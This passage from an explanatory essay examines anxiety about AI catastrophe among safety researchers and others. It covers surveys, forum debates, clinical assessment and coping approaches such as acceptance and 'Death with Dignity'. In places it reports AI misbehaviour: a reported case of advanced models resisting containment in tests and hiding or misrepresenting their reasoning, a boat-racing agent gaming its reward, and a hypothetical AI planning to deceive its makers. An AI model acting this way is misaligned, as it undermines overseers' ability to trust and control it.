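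The sample is also small. If 80 people answered the question about death, the reported 22% could by chance reflect a true figure as low as 13% or as high as 31%. People with difficulties may have been keener to answer a survey about difficulties, which would raise the percentages. But people who found the work unbearable may already have left, and anyone too exhausted to fill in a questionnaire is also missing, which would lower them. Offering a list of problems probably raised the percentages too, since people tick problems they wouldn't have thought to mention.

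### Is it the subject or the job?

Members of the Effective Altruism Forum have argued over whether the strain comes from thinking about the end of the world every day. One of them pointed out that the most common complaints in Greenberg's survey would be familiar to almost anyone starting out in academia, where young, ambitious people also work long hours and compete for status and insecure jobs. This person thought that attributing the strain to the importance of the work was a little too flattering to the people who do it.

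The comparison used figures that an AI model had collected. In a survey by the journal *Nature*, 51% of postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns, close to the 45% in Greenberg's survey who had considered leaving or cutting back. In a study of 302 Australian PhD students, 42% often had imposter thoughts, compared with 60% in Greenberg's survey. A review that combined many studies of PhD students found clinically significant symptoms of depression in 24% and of anxiety in 17%.

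Some of these comparisons are poorly matched. Greenberg's 54% is the share who ticked "anxiety or worry", which is a much lower threshold than clinically significant symptoms. Very few of his respondents appeared to have a disorder, so on the clinical measure they may have been doing better than the PhD students.

A second forum member made the same comparison but drew the opposite conclusion, that AI safety workers are most likely distressed by the subject of their work. Academia is notorious for low pay and for training far more PhDs than it can employ, while AI safety has generous funding. If AI safety workers don't face those pressures but are just as distressed as academics, something else must be distressing them.

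The first member replied that AI safety has plenty of insecurity too. According to a 2025 estimate, there were about 1,100 full-time jobs at organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, though the true number is probably higher. Training programme organisers expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026, many lasting only a few months. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and more recently 4% to 7%. Of 647 people who had completed one of nine fellowships, about a fifth had also done another. Researchers who have to apply for a new position every few months have reason to be anxious, even if the pay is good.

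This is a strong answer to the claim that AI safety lacks the pressures of academia. But it doesn't prove that job insecurity causes the strain, because two groups can be equally unhappy for different reasons.

Fear of death, the least common of the nine difficulties in Greenberg's list, seems to come from the subject, while imposter syndrome seems to come more from the job. Guilt and trouble switching off could come from either. A researcher may stay at her desk until midnight because she thinks lives depend on it, because her contract ends in March, or because her colleagues admire people who stay late. Rodriguez had always believed that she worked hard purely to do good, but she came to see that she also wanted people to admire her and her manager to think well of her.

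The two explanations can also be combined. Another forum member suggested that people change careers and work so hard because they believe the work is enormously important, and that the same belief makes them anxious. On this view, the subject makes ordinary pressures worse. Someone who fails to get a job in AI safety may feel the usual disappointment and also feel that they have lost their chance to help prevent a catastrophe.

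Greenberg's survey could in principle help to settle the question because it covered people working on several causes. People who work on animal welfare often have insecure jobs and strong feelings of guilt, but they don't expect factory farming to kill them and their families. If people working on AI had many more difficulties than people working on animal welfare, that would suggest that the subject itself contributes to the distress. Comparing AI safety workers in permanent jobs with those on short fellowships would test whether job insecurity contributes. But with at most 110 respondents, each group would be too small for a clear answer.

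### Loneliness

Nearly a third of Greenberg's respondents reported loneliness or isolation. One likely reason, which Rodriguez described, is that many people who work on these problems have friends and relatives who don't understand why they consider them so serious, or who don't care enough to change anything. A woman who believes that everyone at her sister's wedding may be dead in ten years will find it hard to say so, and may feel alone even among people who love her.

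Where someone lives probably affects how lonely they feel. One forum member thought the San Francisco Bay Area had enough AI safety workers to fill a sports league, while people elsewhere could find almost no one who understood them. The survey didn't report loneliness by place, so this remains an impression.

Loneliness is also common in the comparison group, and moving to a new city for a short contract is isolating in any kind of work. In a study of 222 doctoral researchers around Berlin, 24% were severely or very severely lonely, though the study took place during the COVID-19 pandemic.

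The link between loneliness and fear of AI may run in both directions. People who fear AI can lose friends who don't share their belief. But lonely people in Guingrich and Graziano's sample of ordinary Americans also viewed AI more negatively in June 2023, when most people had only just heard of chatbots, so few of them can have lost friends over it. Isolated people may have more time to read about the danger and nobody to discuss it with. The London PhD student who quit his lab felt much better, although he hadn't changed his mind about the risk.

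## Whether the distress is a reasonable response or a symptom

Someone who loses sleep over AI may have misunderstood the technology, may have been anxious already and begun to worry about AI too, or may be reacting as anyone would who understood the danger. Each explanation could be right for a different person, and much of what each one assumes can be checked.

### Does the fear rest on a misunderstanding?

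*AI Anxiety* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2017) makes the best-known argument that people fear AI because they misunderstand it. It calls many warnings about AI "alarmist and unrealistic" and attributes them to three mistakes.

One is sociotechnical blindness (the term that the AI anxiety scale later borrowed), which means picturing an AI program and forgetting the people around it. A program does nothing until someone installs it in a machine and connects it to something that matters, such as a furnace or an aeroplane. Johnson and Verdicchio compare takeover scenarios to a stock exchange where bots keep trading after everyone who wanted to make money has gone.

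People also misunderstand the word "autonomous". An autonomous person can choose what to do. Engineers may call a machine autonomous because it moves by itself, like a robot vacuum cleaner, or because its programmers can't predict exactly what it will do. Laypeople hear the word and imagine a machine with a will of its own. Johnson and Verdicchio think even experts make this mistake. One researcher imagined a chess-playing robot that would kill anyone who tried to unplug it and rob banks to pay for chess books. Johnson and Verdicchio criticise this example and ask who gave the robot a knife.

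They also complain that frightening scenarios jump straight to superintelligence. Getting there would take many human decisions about what to fund, build and connect, so no outcome is inevitable.

Much of this is true, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. An AI that killed everyone would have nobody left to run the power stations, which is a real problem for some extinction scenarios. But nuclear war also depends on many human decisions, and people still have good reason to fear it. Human decisions are also part of the usual argument for AI risk, which is that companies will keep building more capable systems and their operators may fail to stop a dangerous one.

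The point about autonomy is weaker, because a machine can do harm without a will of its own. Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, describes a program that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. Instead of finishing the race, it drove in circles through the same target, hitting walls and catching fire, because that scored more. Clark says his fear doesn't depend on whether AI systems are truly self-aware. But he also calls AI "a real and mysterious creature", the sort of metaphor Johnson and Verdicchio warn about. A listener who takes it literally might start to fear malice, even though the program behaved as it did because its reward was badly chosen.

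Johnson and Verdicchio accept that AI could escape human control if people adopt it without adequate limits, and they end by saying that "fear and trepidation are justified". They want people to direct that fear at those who invest in AI, design it and decide when it is safe to use.

### When the people who build AI are afraid

Many of the people who build AI seem to fear it themselves, which suggests that the fear doesn't come mainly from misunderstanding. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report from November, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies, who said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released. In tests, those models had been difficult or impossible to contain. Sources also said that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their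 reasoning or gave a misleading account of it. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", that the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. In Mills's account, neither company said that the employees had misunderstood the technology.

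The journalist's report is good evidence that some people who understand AI are afraid of it. It is weaker evidence of how many are, because it gives no count and worried employees have more reason to talk to the press. "Fear" may also refer to a judgment about danger rather than to distress, since an engineer can think a model is too dangerous to release without being upset about it. Knowing how to build AI also doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects on society, and people who understand the technology disagree about the risk. Yann LeCun, for example, considers it negligible.

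The employees worried about the models and also about the people in charge of them, and this second fear is the kind Johnson and Verdicchio recommended. Researchers told Axios they were afraid that executives would put profit before safety, and several employees thought their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

Research on the general public gives mixed support to the idea that understanding reduces fear. Jo cites a study in which people who knew more about AI were less anxious about it. But Lemay, Basnet and Doleck (2020), in *Fearing the Robot Apocalypse*, concluded that making people readier for new technology was unlikely to relieve AI anxiety, which they traced partly to the real effects of automation and partly to popular talk of killer robots. Both studies used "AI anxiety" in its broad sense. A course on how chatbots work might well help someone who is scared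 of using one, but it might do nothing for someone who has read the technical arguments, or might alarm them further. Bengio, for example, became more afraid as he learned what the new systems could do.

### Does the distress come first?

In late 2022, a LessWrong writer offered readers a different explanation for their terror about AI and a way out of it. He had been in that state himself in 2015 and 2016. Everything felt epic, and even how his organisation handled rubbish at its workshops seemed to affect whether humanity would survive. It ended only after he broke down and came close to suicide. His argument has four steps.

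1. The body's emergency state, with its pounding heart and quick breathing, exists for threats that call for action within minutes.
2. Nobody's survival depends on what they do about AI in the next few minutes.
3. So people whose hearts race at the thought of AI are not responding to their real surroundings.
4. They are really feeling an older pain, and thinking about AI distracts them from it, much as drink distracts an alcoholic.

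He advised such readers to notice the fear in their bodies, a little at a time, instead of trying to reason it away. He believed that people who work on the danger while still in this state make things worse. He said repeatedly that he was not denying the risk from AI.

One reader disputed the first step with the example of a prisoner who will die of thirst in a few days, locked in a room with a five-digit lock on the door. At one second per try, testing all 100,000 codes takes almost 28 hours. No single minute matters much, but the prisoner needs to start soon and keep going. Another reader replied that a pounding heart still wouldn't help, because opening the door takes calm, patient work. That seems right, but it shows only that panic is unhelpful.

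The jump from the third step to the fourth is harder to defend. A man waiting two weeks for a cancer test result may feel his heart race every evening, though nothing he does will change the result. This reaction doesn't have to come from a buried trauma. Human bodies may simply be bad at handling dangers that last for months.

The fourth step depends on what other people are feeling, and readers disagreed about that. Some recognised themselves in the description. One reader had been in severe distress that fixed on ideas from the forum, and thought those ideas had worsened it but not caused it. Another had feared nuclear war and environmental collapse as a young person, long before AI seemed worth worrying about, and eventually decided that it all came from not wanting to die. A third knew two people whose dread about the environment seemed to mask panic attacks that had started for other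 reasons. But others said that their experience was nothing like this and that they still expected AGI to wipe out humanity.

Many critics objected to the post's claim that everyone terrified of the end of the world was living in an illusion, though they would have accepted it about some people. One also complained that the theory can't be disproved, because its defenders can dismiss any disagreement as part of the addiction. The writer A. Nobody makes the same mistake about the other side by treating every doubt about AI risk as a defence mechanism.

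Even a correct diagnosis wouldn't show how dangerous AI is. A woman who checks her cooker every night because her mother died in a fire may still find a gas leak. The writer accepted that the same is true of AI, so his theory is only about suffering and how to relieve it.

### The appeal of knowing

The appeal of special knowledge, like pain, could attach someone to a frightening belief. Greenberg said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that this appeal draws people in many fields besides AI. Rodriguez, the host, admitted to a "bit of a saviour complex". She felt attached to the idea that she might be one of a few people who could make a difference, and thought this was partly why she felt so guilty when she rested.

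Feeling that they know about a danger others have missed can give someone a sense of importance and perhaps friends who share the belief. This could explain why they keep returning to a subject that makes them miserable. If the danger turned out to be small, they might lose those things along with their fear. The belief's appeal is still poor evidence that it is false. A doctor who notices the first cases of a new disease may also enjoy having special knowledge, but the patients are still ill. The appeal does give believers a reason to check whether they would notice evidence that the danger is small.

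### Telling which came first

If an anxious person reads about AI and becomes frightened, it is hard to know how much of the fear came from the reading and how much from the existing anxiety, but the two explanations predict different things.

| What to look at | If distress came first | If the belief came first |
|---|---|---|
| The years before the person met the argument | Similar dread about other dangers | Often no unusual anxiety |
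| After successful treatment for anxiety | The estimate of the risk may fall as well | The person feels better but the estimate stays put |
| After convincing good news about AI safety | The dread moves to something else | The dread fades |

None of these is decisive for one person. Someone might keep a high estimate out of habit after the anxiety that produced it has gone. Comparing large groups over several years would be more reliable.

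Reading about AI can cause at least brief fear, as it did in Johanna's experiment, but an anxious temperament may also make people gloomier about AI, since Guingrich and Graziano's survey linked neuroticism to a more negative view of it. Temperament probably also affects how often people dwell on the danger. Greenberg's team found that some members of the general public think about death five times a day, while others go more than a year without thinking about it.

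Both influences can also affect the same person, as they may have affected the LessWrong reader whose panic attacks followed an illness and bad news about AI.

### Warranted, proportionate and useful fear

Calling fear of AI reasonable could mean that it is warranted (there is something to fear), proportionate (the person is as afraid as the danger justifies) or useful (being afraid does some good).

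In *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety*, the philosopher James Fritz shows how easily a fear can be warranted. In one of his examples, someone has entered you in a lottery against your will. One of 1,000 slips has your name on it, and if it comes up, you must give away your most prized possessions and spend three months in solitary confinement. Some anxiety seems appropriate, even though the chance is only 0.1%, and Fritz thinks the same would be true at one in 100,000. He starts from the simple view that anxiety about an outcome is fitting whenever the outcome would be bad and the person's evidence doesn't settle whether it will happen.

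On that view, even Priya, who put the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a thousand, has grounds for a little anxiety, since her estimate matches the odds in the lottery. Whether a fear is warranted depends on the evidence available at the time, so it can be warranted even if the disaster never comes. But this standard is so low that cancer, car crashes and identity theft also warrant some anxiety.

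A stricter test is whether the feeling is proportionate to the threat, and people can fail it by feeling too little. Fritz imagines learning that there is a significant chance of massive ecological disaster and feeling only the twinge he gets when his niece looks likely to stub her toe. He thinks that reaction is too weak for such a threat, and that feeling nothing would be no better. By this standard, Tom, who stays cheerful despite putting the risk from AI at 20%, is underreacting.

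However, it is hard to say how much fear would be proportionate. Most people would be very frightened by a 20% chance of losing a sister. An AI catastrophe could kill about eight billion people, but nobody can be billions of times more frightened than that. If fear had to match the stakes, even people who took the risk seriously would feel too little of it. Fritz argues that the same problem arises with ordinary dangers, because there are far too many for anyone to feel all the anxiety these dangers warrant and still live well.

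This is why the usefulness of anxiety needs a separate test. Anxiety can make people look for information and act more carefully. Someone who fears a stock market crash can't prevent it but can spread their savings more widely. In another of Fritz's cases, someone you love has just had an operation that is equally likely to have saved them or harmed them irreparably, and you have to wait five minutes to find out. Your anxiety is warranted and perhaps proportionate, but it can't help either of you. For most readers, a possible AI catastrophe is much more like the wait after the operation than the stock market crash, though the wait may last for decades.

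People sometimes hold on to useless fear because they think losing it would mean they had stopped caring. Fritz answers this with a variation on the hospital case, in which someone injects you with a drug that removes your anxiety while you wait. You still love the patient as much as before. Likewise, a father who stops lying awake over AI doesn't love his daughter any less.

*Be not afraid* (Paytas, 2021) goes further and argues that it would be better to have no fear at all. People can want to avoid a threat without fearing it, and Paytas thinks that a fearless person would act more reliably on their values. If so, even an accurate fear could be worth losing. But few people can choose to be fearless, and someone who has never been frightened by AI may never read about it.

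Rodriguez was drawn to the idea that constant alarm was the correct response to the size of the danger. Greenberg then asked her to imagine a magic dial that controlled how much fear she felt, a thought experiment he credits to the psychologist David Burns. She said at once that she would turn it a long way down, though not to zero. Her view of the danger hadn't changed, but she no longer treated its size as a reason to be so afraid.

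A fear can also be useful without being warranted. A man who believes a baseless rumour that AI will shut down the power grid might buy torches and tinned food, then be glad of them when a storm cuts off his electricity.

### How a clinician would judge

A psychiatrist can't settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but can still decide whether a patient needs help. Jo recommends an interview about what the patient fears and how it affects their life. To assess reality testing, the clinician asks whether the patient's beliefs have valid grounds or have become fixed and unrealistic. The clinician also considers whether the fear is persistently out of proportion to the threat, and whether it leads the patient to avoid work, information or other people.

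Jo then looks at the consequences, such as poor sleep, worse performance at work or in study, withdrawal from other people and thoughts of suicide. Clinicians should also ask whether the patient can't stop searching for AI news, or uses a chatbot for reassurance in place of human company. Standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression can help, because they measure symptoms whatever the patient is afraid of.

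Nadia and Martin are two invented patients. Both are 34, work in offices and think there is a 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2050.

| | Nadia | Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Reality testing | Lowered her estimate from 30% after reading a critic | Can say what evidence would change his mind |
| Fear | A few bad evenings a month | Most of every day for four months |
| Avoidance | Uses AI at work when it helps | Avoids the office because his colleagues use AI |
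| Sleep | About seven hours | About four hours, because he gets up to check AI news |
| Work and company | Working, and sees friends most weeks | Off work for three weeks, and talks mainly to a chatbot |
| Safety | No thoughts of suicide | Sometimes thinks about killing himself |

Nadia is worried and sometimes sad, but nothing here suggests that she is ill. Martin needs help, and his thoughts of suicide make it urgent. A clinician should ask him directly whether he has a plan and the means to carry it out, and make sure he is safe before discussing anything else. Martin's estimate of the risk from AI can't explain the difference between them, because Nadia's is the same.

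Martin's estimate of the risk of extinction isn't a sign of delusion either, since Geoffrey Hinton and other well-known researchers give similar or higher figures. His reality testing would be in doubt if he believed, whatever the evidence, that an AI had chosen him as its messenger and was speaking to him through his neighbour's television. That belief would be just as worrying in someone who put the risk at zero.

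Proportion is the hardest of Jo's criteria to apply to fear of extinction. A therapist can tell a patient who is terrified of lifts how rarely lifts fall, but nobody has comparable figures for AI. A therapist who puts the risk at 0.1% may think Martin's fear excessive, while one who puts it at 50% may think it reasonable and miss how ill he is. Sleep, work and safety are better guides because therapists who disagree about AI can still agree about them. Jo's criteria come from a literature review and from general psychiatric practice, and the review gives no cut-off score for when fear of AI needs treatment.

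Martin may also have been depressed before he read anything about AI, so a clinician should ask about earlier episodes and about the rest of his life. The answers could change his treatment. If in three months he is sleeping, working and seeing his friends, and no longer thinks about suicide, the treatment has worked, even if he still puts the risk at 20%.

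## Coping by acceptance and by choice of attitude

Martin could recover without changing his mind about AI because people's feelings about a danger depend partly on how they choose to face it. Several writers who think AI will probably kill everyone have explained how they stay calm, or at least keep going, without lowering their estimates of the risk. Most of them wrote on LessWrong for readers who shared their pessimism, and their evidence is mainly that their methods worked for them.

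### A goal that AI can't take away

Sabien (2023), in *A Way To Be Okay*, borrows a theory that people feel all right only while they have a plan and expect it to succeed. A man who plans to retire to the coast loses his plan when he comes to believe that AI will kill everyone first. According to the theory, he will then become depressed, search frantically for a new plan or ignore the evidence. Sabien proposes a plan that can succeed even if the world ends, and builds it up roughly as follows.

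1. Stop blaming yourself for failing to do things that were never possible. Sabien calls these fabricated options.
2. Notice that you can choose what counts as winning. Sabien tells middle-school pupils not to wait for their parents to admit they were unfair, because stubborn parents could then keep them unhappy for ever.
3. Identify with the values that guide your choices, and less with your present job or circumstances.
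4. Count it as a win if you did the best you could with what you had.

Extinction would still be a terrible loss to someone who thinks this way, but Sabien says it "can't quite cut at the core of you". He sees a frighteningly high chance that he will die before his child turns 12, and expects that nothing he tries will work. He keeps trying anyway, and thinks judging himself by the outcome would make him erratic, depressed and less useful.

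Sabien also argues that good years keep their value after they end. His example is girls in Afghanistan, who went to school for nearly two decades before the Taliban returned to power in 2021. He says those years still happened and the girls had better lives because of them, though he takes no position on whether the American occupation was right.

This approach suits people who hold themselves responsible for things they can't control. Sabien warns that many people have the opposite problem and blame everything on circumstances, so the first step could give them another excuse.

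A conscientious person may also struggle with the last step, because it is hard to know whether you have done your best. A researcher who goes home at six could spend the evening wondering if she should have stayed until eight. Sabien replies that "best" means what a real person with limited energy can manage, and that any higher standard is another fabricated option. That helps only if she can tell whether she had to stop or chose to. More than half of the people in Greenberg's survey felt guilty because of their work, which suggests that many can't tell the difference.

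After a discussion with the writer Logan Strohl, Sabien added that he had been "just wrong" about something and that people should be potential "Knights of Infinite Resignation". The phrase comes from the philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, whose knight gives up hope of marrying the princess he loves but goes on loving her. Sabien tends instead to look for another way to serve the same deeper value. A man who will never have grandchildren might follow Sabien by teaching other people's children, or follow the knight by continuing to want grandchildren and bearing it. Sabien thought the difference was important but had not worked out how it fitted into his method.

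### What the Stoics would add

Sabien describes his outlook as a sort of "Stoic mentality". The handbook of Epictetus, a Stoic teacher of the first and second centuries, opens by separating what is up to us, such as our judgements and desires, from what isn't, such as our bodies and reputations. Cicero reports a Stoic comparison with an archer, whose real aim is to do everything he can to shoot straight, because he can't control whether the arrow hits.

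The Stoics went further than Sabien. They thought good character was the only real good, so nothing outside it could truly harm a person. Epictetus advised parents kissing a child to remind themselves that the child was mortal, so that they would not be distraught if the child died. Sabien borrows the Stoics' way of setting goals but not their view of what is worth wanting, and he thinks his child's death would be a real and enormous loss.

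### Remedies, and ailments that have none

Sabien wrote his essay alongside Gretta Duleba's companion piece, *Another Way to Be Okay* (2023). Duleba worked for years as a therapist before she joined MIRI. She later gave a speech on the same ideas, *For every ailment under the sun*, whose title comes from a nursery rhyme. In the rhyme, some ailments have a remedy, which you should try to find, and others have none, which you should "never mind".

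Duleba recommends that people act on what they can control and accept what they can't. She says existential risk is mostly beyond the control of even leading AI researchers, because none of them will save everyone alone. In her view, people who refuse to accept this try to control the uncontrollable and become anxious, or grow angry with everyone, or become depressed.

Acceptance as she practises it is hard work, and she still minds the loss. She pictures in detail the future she used to expect and asks what she loved about it. Then she reminds herself that it was only ever a prediction. She compares it with the future she now expects and notes the differences, a few of which may be a relief. Rage, fear and sadness build up until she wonders whether she can stand them, and then they subside. She drinks some water, rests and gets on with her day. She repeats this over time, since nobody can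 finish grieving for something so large in one go.

One mother of three can "barely breathe" when she thinks directly about the possibility that her children's lives will be short. But she has noticed that her body can't sustain that intensity for long, and that when the feeling subsides, her children are still there.

As for what people can control, she tells readers they may work on something unrelated to AI. She used to help clients with relationships and sex, which did nothing to prevent extinction, but she hopes it made the world slightly more worth saving.

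Sorting worries into two groups is harder when people have a little influence. One vote or donation might affect AI policy, though probably not by much. In *A Guide to the Good Life* (2009), the philosopher William Irvine addressed this problem with the example of a tennis player, who can influence the result of a match but can't control it. He advised the player to aim to play as well as possible, which the player can control. A campaigner could likewise treat writing to their representative this week as something to do, and whether the law passes as something to accept.

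One reader agreed with much of Duleba's and Sabien's advice but wrote, "I am still not okay". They craved ignorance, envied their wife, who had never heard of these beliefs, and resented AI researchers and some of MIRI's founders. They were also thinking of leaving LessWrong for good. Duleba told them to do whatever they needed to do, and hoped they could find someone to talk to who already knew about the danger and wouldn't be hurt by the conversation.

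Another reader thought Duleba had made acceptance too difficult. This person said that with enough practice, you simply decide that all is well and move on, without grief. Someone else compared this to shouting "You'll be fine!" at a man falling into lava. The reader did warn against becoming so accepting that you no longer act.

Research on bereavement doesn't support Duleba's claim that people facing a big loss either grieve or go numb. The psychologist George Bonanno and his colleagues followed 205 older Americans from before the death of a husband or wife until 18 months afterwards. Nearly half had little depression at any point, and few had the delayed distress that would be expected if they had been putting off grief. Someone who accepts a gloomy forecast without crying isn't necessarily hiding from it. Duleba's steps are probably most useful to people who already feel grief and are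 afraid of it.

### Accepting a feeling without accepting the future

Therapists also use the word "acceptance", but in a different sense. In acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), clients learn to make room for painful thoughts and feelings while continuing to do what they value. Dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), which Marsha Linehan developed for people with very intense emotions, includes a similar skill.

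Ruby adapts these ideas in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, and stresses accepting the emotion, not the situation, which Ruby thinks is awful and wants to change. A person can share this view and still decide that sadness is tolerable and let it stay. Ruby calls the alternative "Struggling", which means treating the feeling as an emergency and putting all one's effort into getting rid of it. Struggling makes people more miserable and can push them into useless action. Ruby has a reminder to accept unpleasant emotions tattooed on one wrist.

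Ruby goes on eating good meals, listening to music and playing with a young daughter while feeling the dread. The dread sometimes makes a meal a little worse, but it is more likely to fade into the background when Ruby doesn't fight it.

A 2006 experiment gives this some support. Laura Campbell-Sills and her colleagues showed a distressing film to 60 people with anxiety or mood disorders, and told half to accept their emotions and half to suppress them. Both groups were about equally upset during the film, but those who accepted their feelings recovered better afterwards, and their heart rates fell while the others' rose. The result supports Ruby's claim that fighting a feeling makes it worse. It gives less support to living with dread indefinitely, because a short film is much easier to bear than years of expecting extinction.

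These methods differ in what a person accepts and what happens to the distress.

| | What to accept | What to do about the distress |
|---|---|---|
| Epictetus | Everything that isn't up to you | Correct the judgement that causes it |
| Sabien | That you can't guarantee the outcome | Grieve, and judge yourself by your effort |
| Duleba | That your role is small | Feel it fully for a while, then put it aside |
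| Ruby | The feeling itself | Let it stay while you do other things |

A woman who can't stop thinking about her son's future might find Epictetus's advice cold and Duleba's overwhelming, but still manage to go to her son's football match while feeling sad, as Ruby would.

### Dignity when the odds look hopeless

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post usually known as "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, and that this made it hard to stay motivated. Doubling an almost-zero chance of survival still leaves it almost zero. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* describes how people in this position may stop working and either lie in bed depressed or spend their salaries on short-term pleasures.

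Yudkowsky's solution was to aim for a goal still within reach, helping humanity die with slightly more dignity. Suppose a researcher finds signs that an AI is planning to deceive its makers, and the managers carry on anyway. Everyone still dies, but Yudkowsky thinks this is more dignified because somebody understood the danger and warned of it.

He measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, meaning the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction. Humanity gains one point each time those odds double.

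| Chance of survival before | After one more point | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 18% | 8 |
| 50% | 67% | 17 |

On this scale, a pessimist who helps raise the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% has achieved as much as an optimist who helps raise it from 50% to 67%. Ten points would raise a 0.1% chance to about 51%, though Yudkowsky told readers not to set their hearts on gaining that many.

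The scale is good for morale but a poor guide to how many lives are at stake. With eight billion people alive, a point gained by the pessimist saves about 8 million lives on average, while a point gained by the optimist saves about 1.3 billion. Yudkowsky seems to have taken this into account himself. He said he had worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when survival looked about 50% likely, and that he was now trying a little less hard.

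Yudkowsky also meant dignity to keep desperate people honest. Someone who can't bear the odds may assume that one unlikely thing will go right, since otherwise everyone dies anyway, and then make another such assumption when more bad news arrives. After five assumptions that each have a 20% chance of being true, they are planning for a world with a 0.03% chance of existing (0.2⁵). He called this undignified, along with lying to keep others calm and unethical schemes to save the world.

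In the post's final answer, Yudkowsky told readers that the post was an April Fool's joke if they wanted it to be. According to a later comment that he approved, only that answer and the title, which presented dying with dignity as MIRI's new strategy, were jokes.

### Refusing to accept defeat

Some readers found the post devastating. One said it had brought them to tears and asked for mental health advice. Another objected to the word "dignity". A colleague of Yudkowsky's apologised and suggested that someone explain how to make a web browser replace it with a sillier word. But a third reader said the post had finally convinced them to try to solve the alignment problem.

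Ruby's *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* (2022) reported that many people in the community had become more worried within two weeks. AI laboratories also published very impressive results during that time, so the post wasn't the only cause.

One reply to Yudkowsky, which began with a swear word, rejected the idea of aiming for a dignified death because its writer thought this amounted, emotionally, to giving up. If humanity survived, the writer didn't want to remember having had that goal. They would instead think carefully, make a plan, play some rousing music and get to work, so that if things went well they could say they had met the challenge.

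Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted Yudkowsky's strategy but disliked its name. A web search for "dying with dignity" brings up articles about terminally ill people who choose to end their lives, which Ladish did not find inspiring. Ladish preferred "play to your outs", advice that a losing *Magic: The Gathering* player can follow while knowing that the card they need probably won't come.

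The main objection was that people worried about AI, unlike card players, don't know what is in the deck. They may bet on something that could never have worked, and spoil chances they hadn't noticed. For example, someone who believes public panic is the only hope might start one and ruin quiet negotiations that were going well. One reader told anyone who adopts the idea to imagine a person screaming at them that they will never know all their outs.

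Ladish agreed that outs are hard to find and knew of none, so playing to them might mean spending most of one's time looking for them. Ladish also thought that too few people were trying to make good plans. A leading alignment researcher had just told Ladish that hearing Yudkowsky say every plan would fail had made them less motivated.

Another reader defended dignity as a way to choose between plans. If two plans both seem to leave the chance of survival at zero, it may still be obvious which is more dignified, just as a doctor can see that one treatment is more careful than another without knowing whether either will work.

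A colleague of Yudkowsky's thought both attitudes were useful but had different dangers. People who refuse to accept defeat may lose touch with reality, and people who aim for dignity may lose heart. The colleague advised readers to try both and keep whichever worked. This seems sensible, since the two sides mostly recommended the same work and disagreed about what would get people to do it.

### Refusing the drama

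Journalists often ask Yudkowsky how he copes with the end of the world. He gave his fullest answer in December 2025 in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, which describes three methods. He wrote it because Raymond Arnold, a fellow member of LessWrong, thought he should.

Yudkowsky's first way of coping is to avoid becoming a stock character. He writes fiction, and thinks that a man driven mad by the coming apocalypse is a cliché. At about nine, he similarly decided not to grow up like Raistlin Majere, the clever and bitter wizard of the *Dragonlance* fantasy novels. An intelligent character wouldn't make his distress worse for dramatic effect, so Yudkowsky tries not to either.

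The second is to remember that the end of the world isn't about him. Yudkowsky once met someone who believed they were about to create AGI. He talked them out of it, and they began to agonise over having almost destroyed the world. He thought they were still making themselves the centre of the story. He sympathises with President Truman, who was furious when the physicist Robert Oppenheimer expressed remorse to him about the atomic bomb. One reader wondered whether it was Truman who was making the bomb about himself.

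Yudkowsky's third method is to decide to stay sane. He compares this to a trick he occasionally uses to get out of bed. He pictures himself getting up in a few seconds, makes that picture his plan even though it feels like a prediction, and lets it happen. He thinks that people who keep telling themselves it is natural to fall apart under stress are planning to fall apart, so he refuses to plan for it himself.

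He doesn't claim that this works on all suffering. Touching a hot stove hurts no matter what a person expects, and he thinks medication may be easier and more effective than clear thinking for a problem in brain chemistry. But he calls doing crazy things because the world is ending "a skill issue", meaning that people may be able to learn not to do them.

Yudkowsky suspects that his own methods will help almost no one else. He has practised them for so long that he barely notices them, and says readers probably can't just copy them. He offers them as an example to encourage people to find their own.

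Advice to choose one's attitude does seem to help some people. Arnold had noticed a tendency to be melodramatic about AI, and found it useful to hear that this was optional. Another reader once asked a friend with anorexia if she had considered not being anorexic, and two weeks later she thanked the reader for helping to cure her. The reader expects such advice to be useless to more than 95% of people, and anorexia can kill, so nobody should rely on the advice in place of treatment. But a few people may be acting out a role they think the situation demands, and may need only permission to stop.

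One reader had trouble sleeping and didn't know why until a girlfriend pointed out their bedtime reading, a book on existential risk called *The Precipice*. They slept well once they stopped reading it in bed. A doctoral student in clinical psychology recommended self-compassion exercises, which teach people to treat themselves as kindly as they would a friend. The student liked this approach for existential anxiety because it works even if nothing in the world changes, and it doesn't assume the person is worrying too much.

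### Staying sane also requires knowing what to do

A commenter on the post thought that Yudkowsky had explained only what to avoid. People may not know what a sane response to the end of the world would be, because it is so unlike anything they have dealt with. Someone who has always lived to leave a mark on the world could avoid every clichéd response and still not know how to spend their days.

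One person replied with a minimal plan of staying still and dying quietly, on the grounds that this is better than going mad and that anyone who thinks of a better plan can switch to it. Another suggested devoting part of one's effort to saving the world. A third person thought that people who want to leave a mark could try to contribute to something bigger than themselves now, since helping people today matters as much as helping them after one's death.

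The first reply answers the objection only if sanity means not behaving wildly. Someone who does nothing for three years because he can't think of anything better is calm, but his friends would be right to worry about him. The third reply is more useful because it gives him something to do that is worthwhile however long the world lasts, such as teaching an evening class or visiting his aunt. Sabien's and Duleba's methods both include doing something worthwhile, so they provide more of what the commenter found missing.

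Another reader doubted that people go mad by default, since many who expect doom in the near future carry on with their lives, as do many who know they are dying. If that is right, some of Yudkowsky's calm may come from ordinary human resilience rather than his methods.

### Should feelings match the facts?
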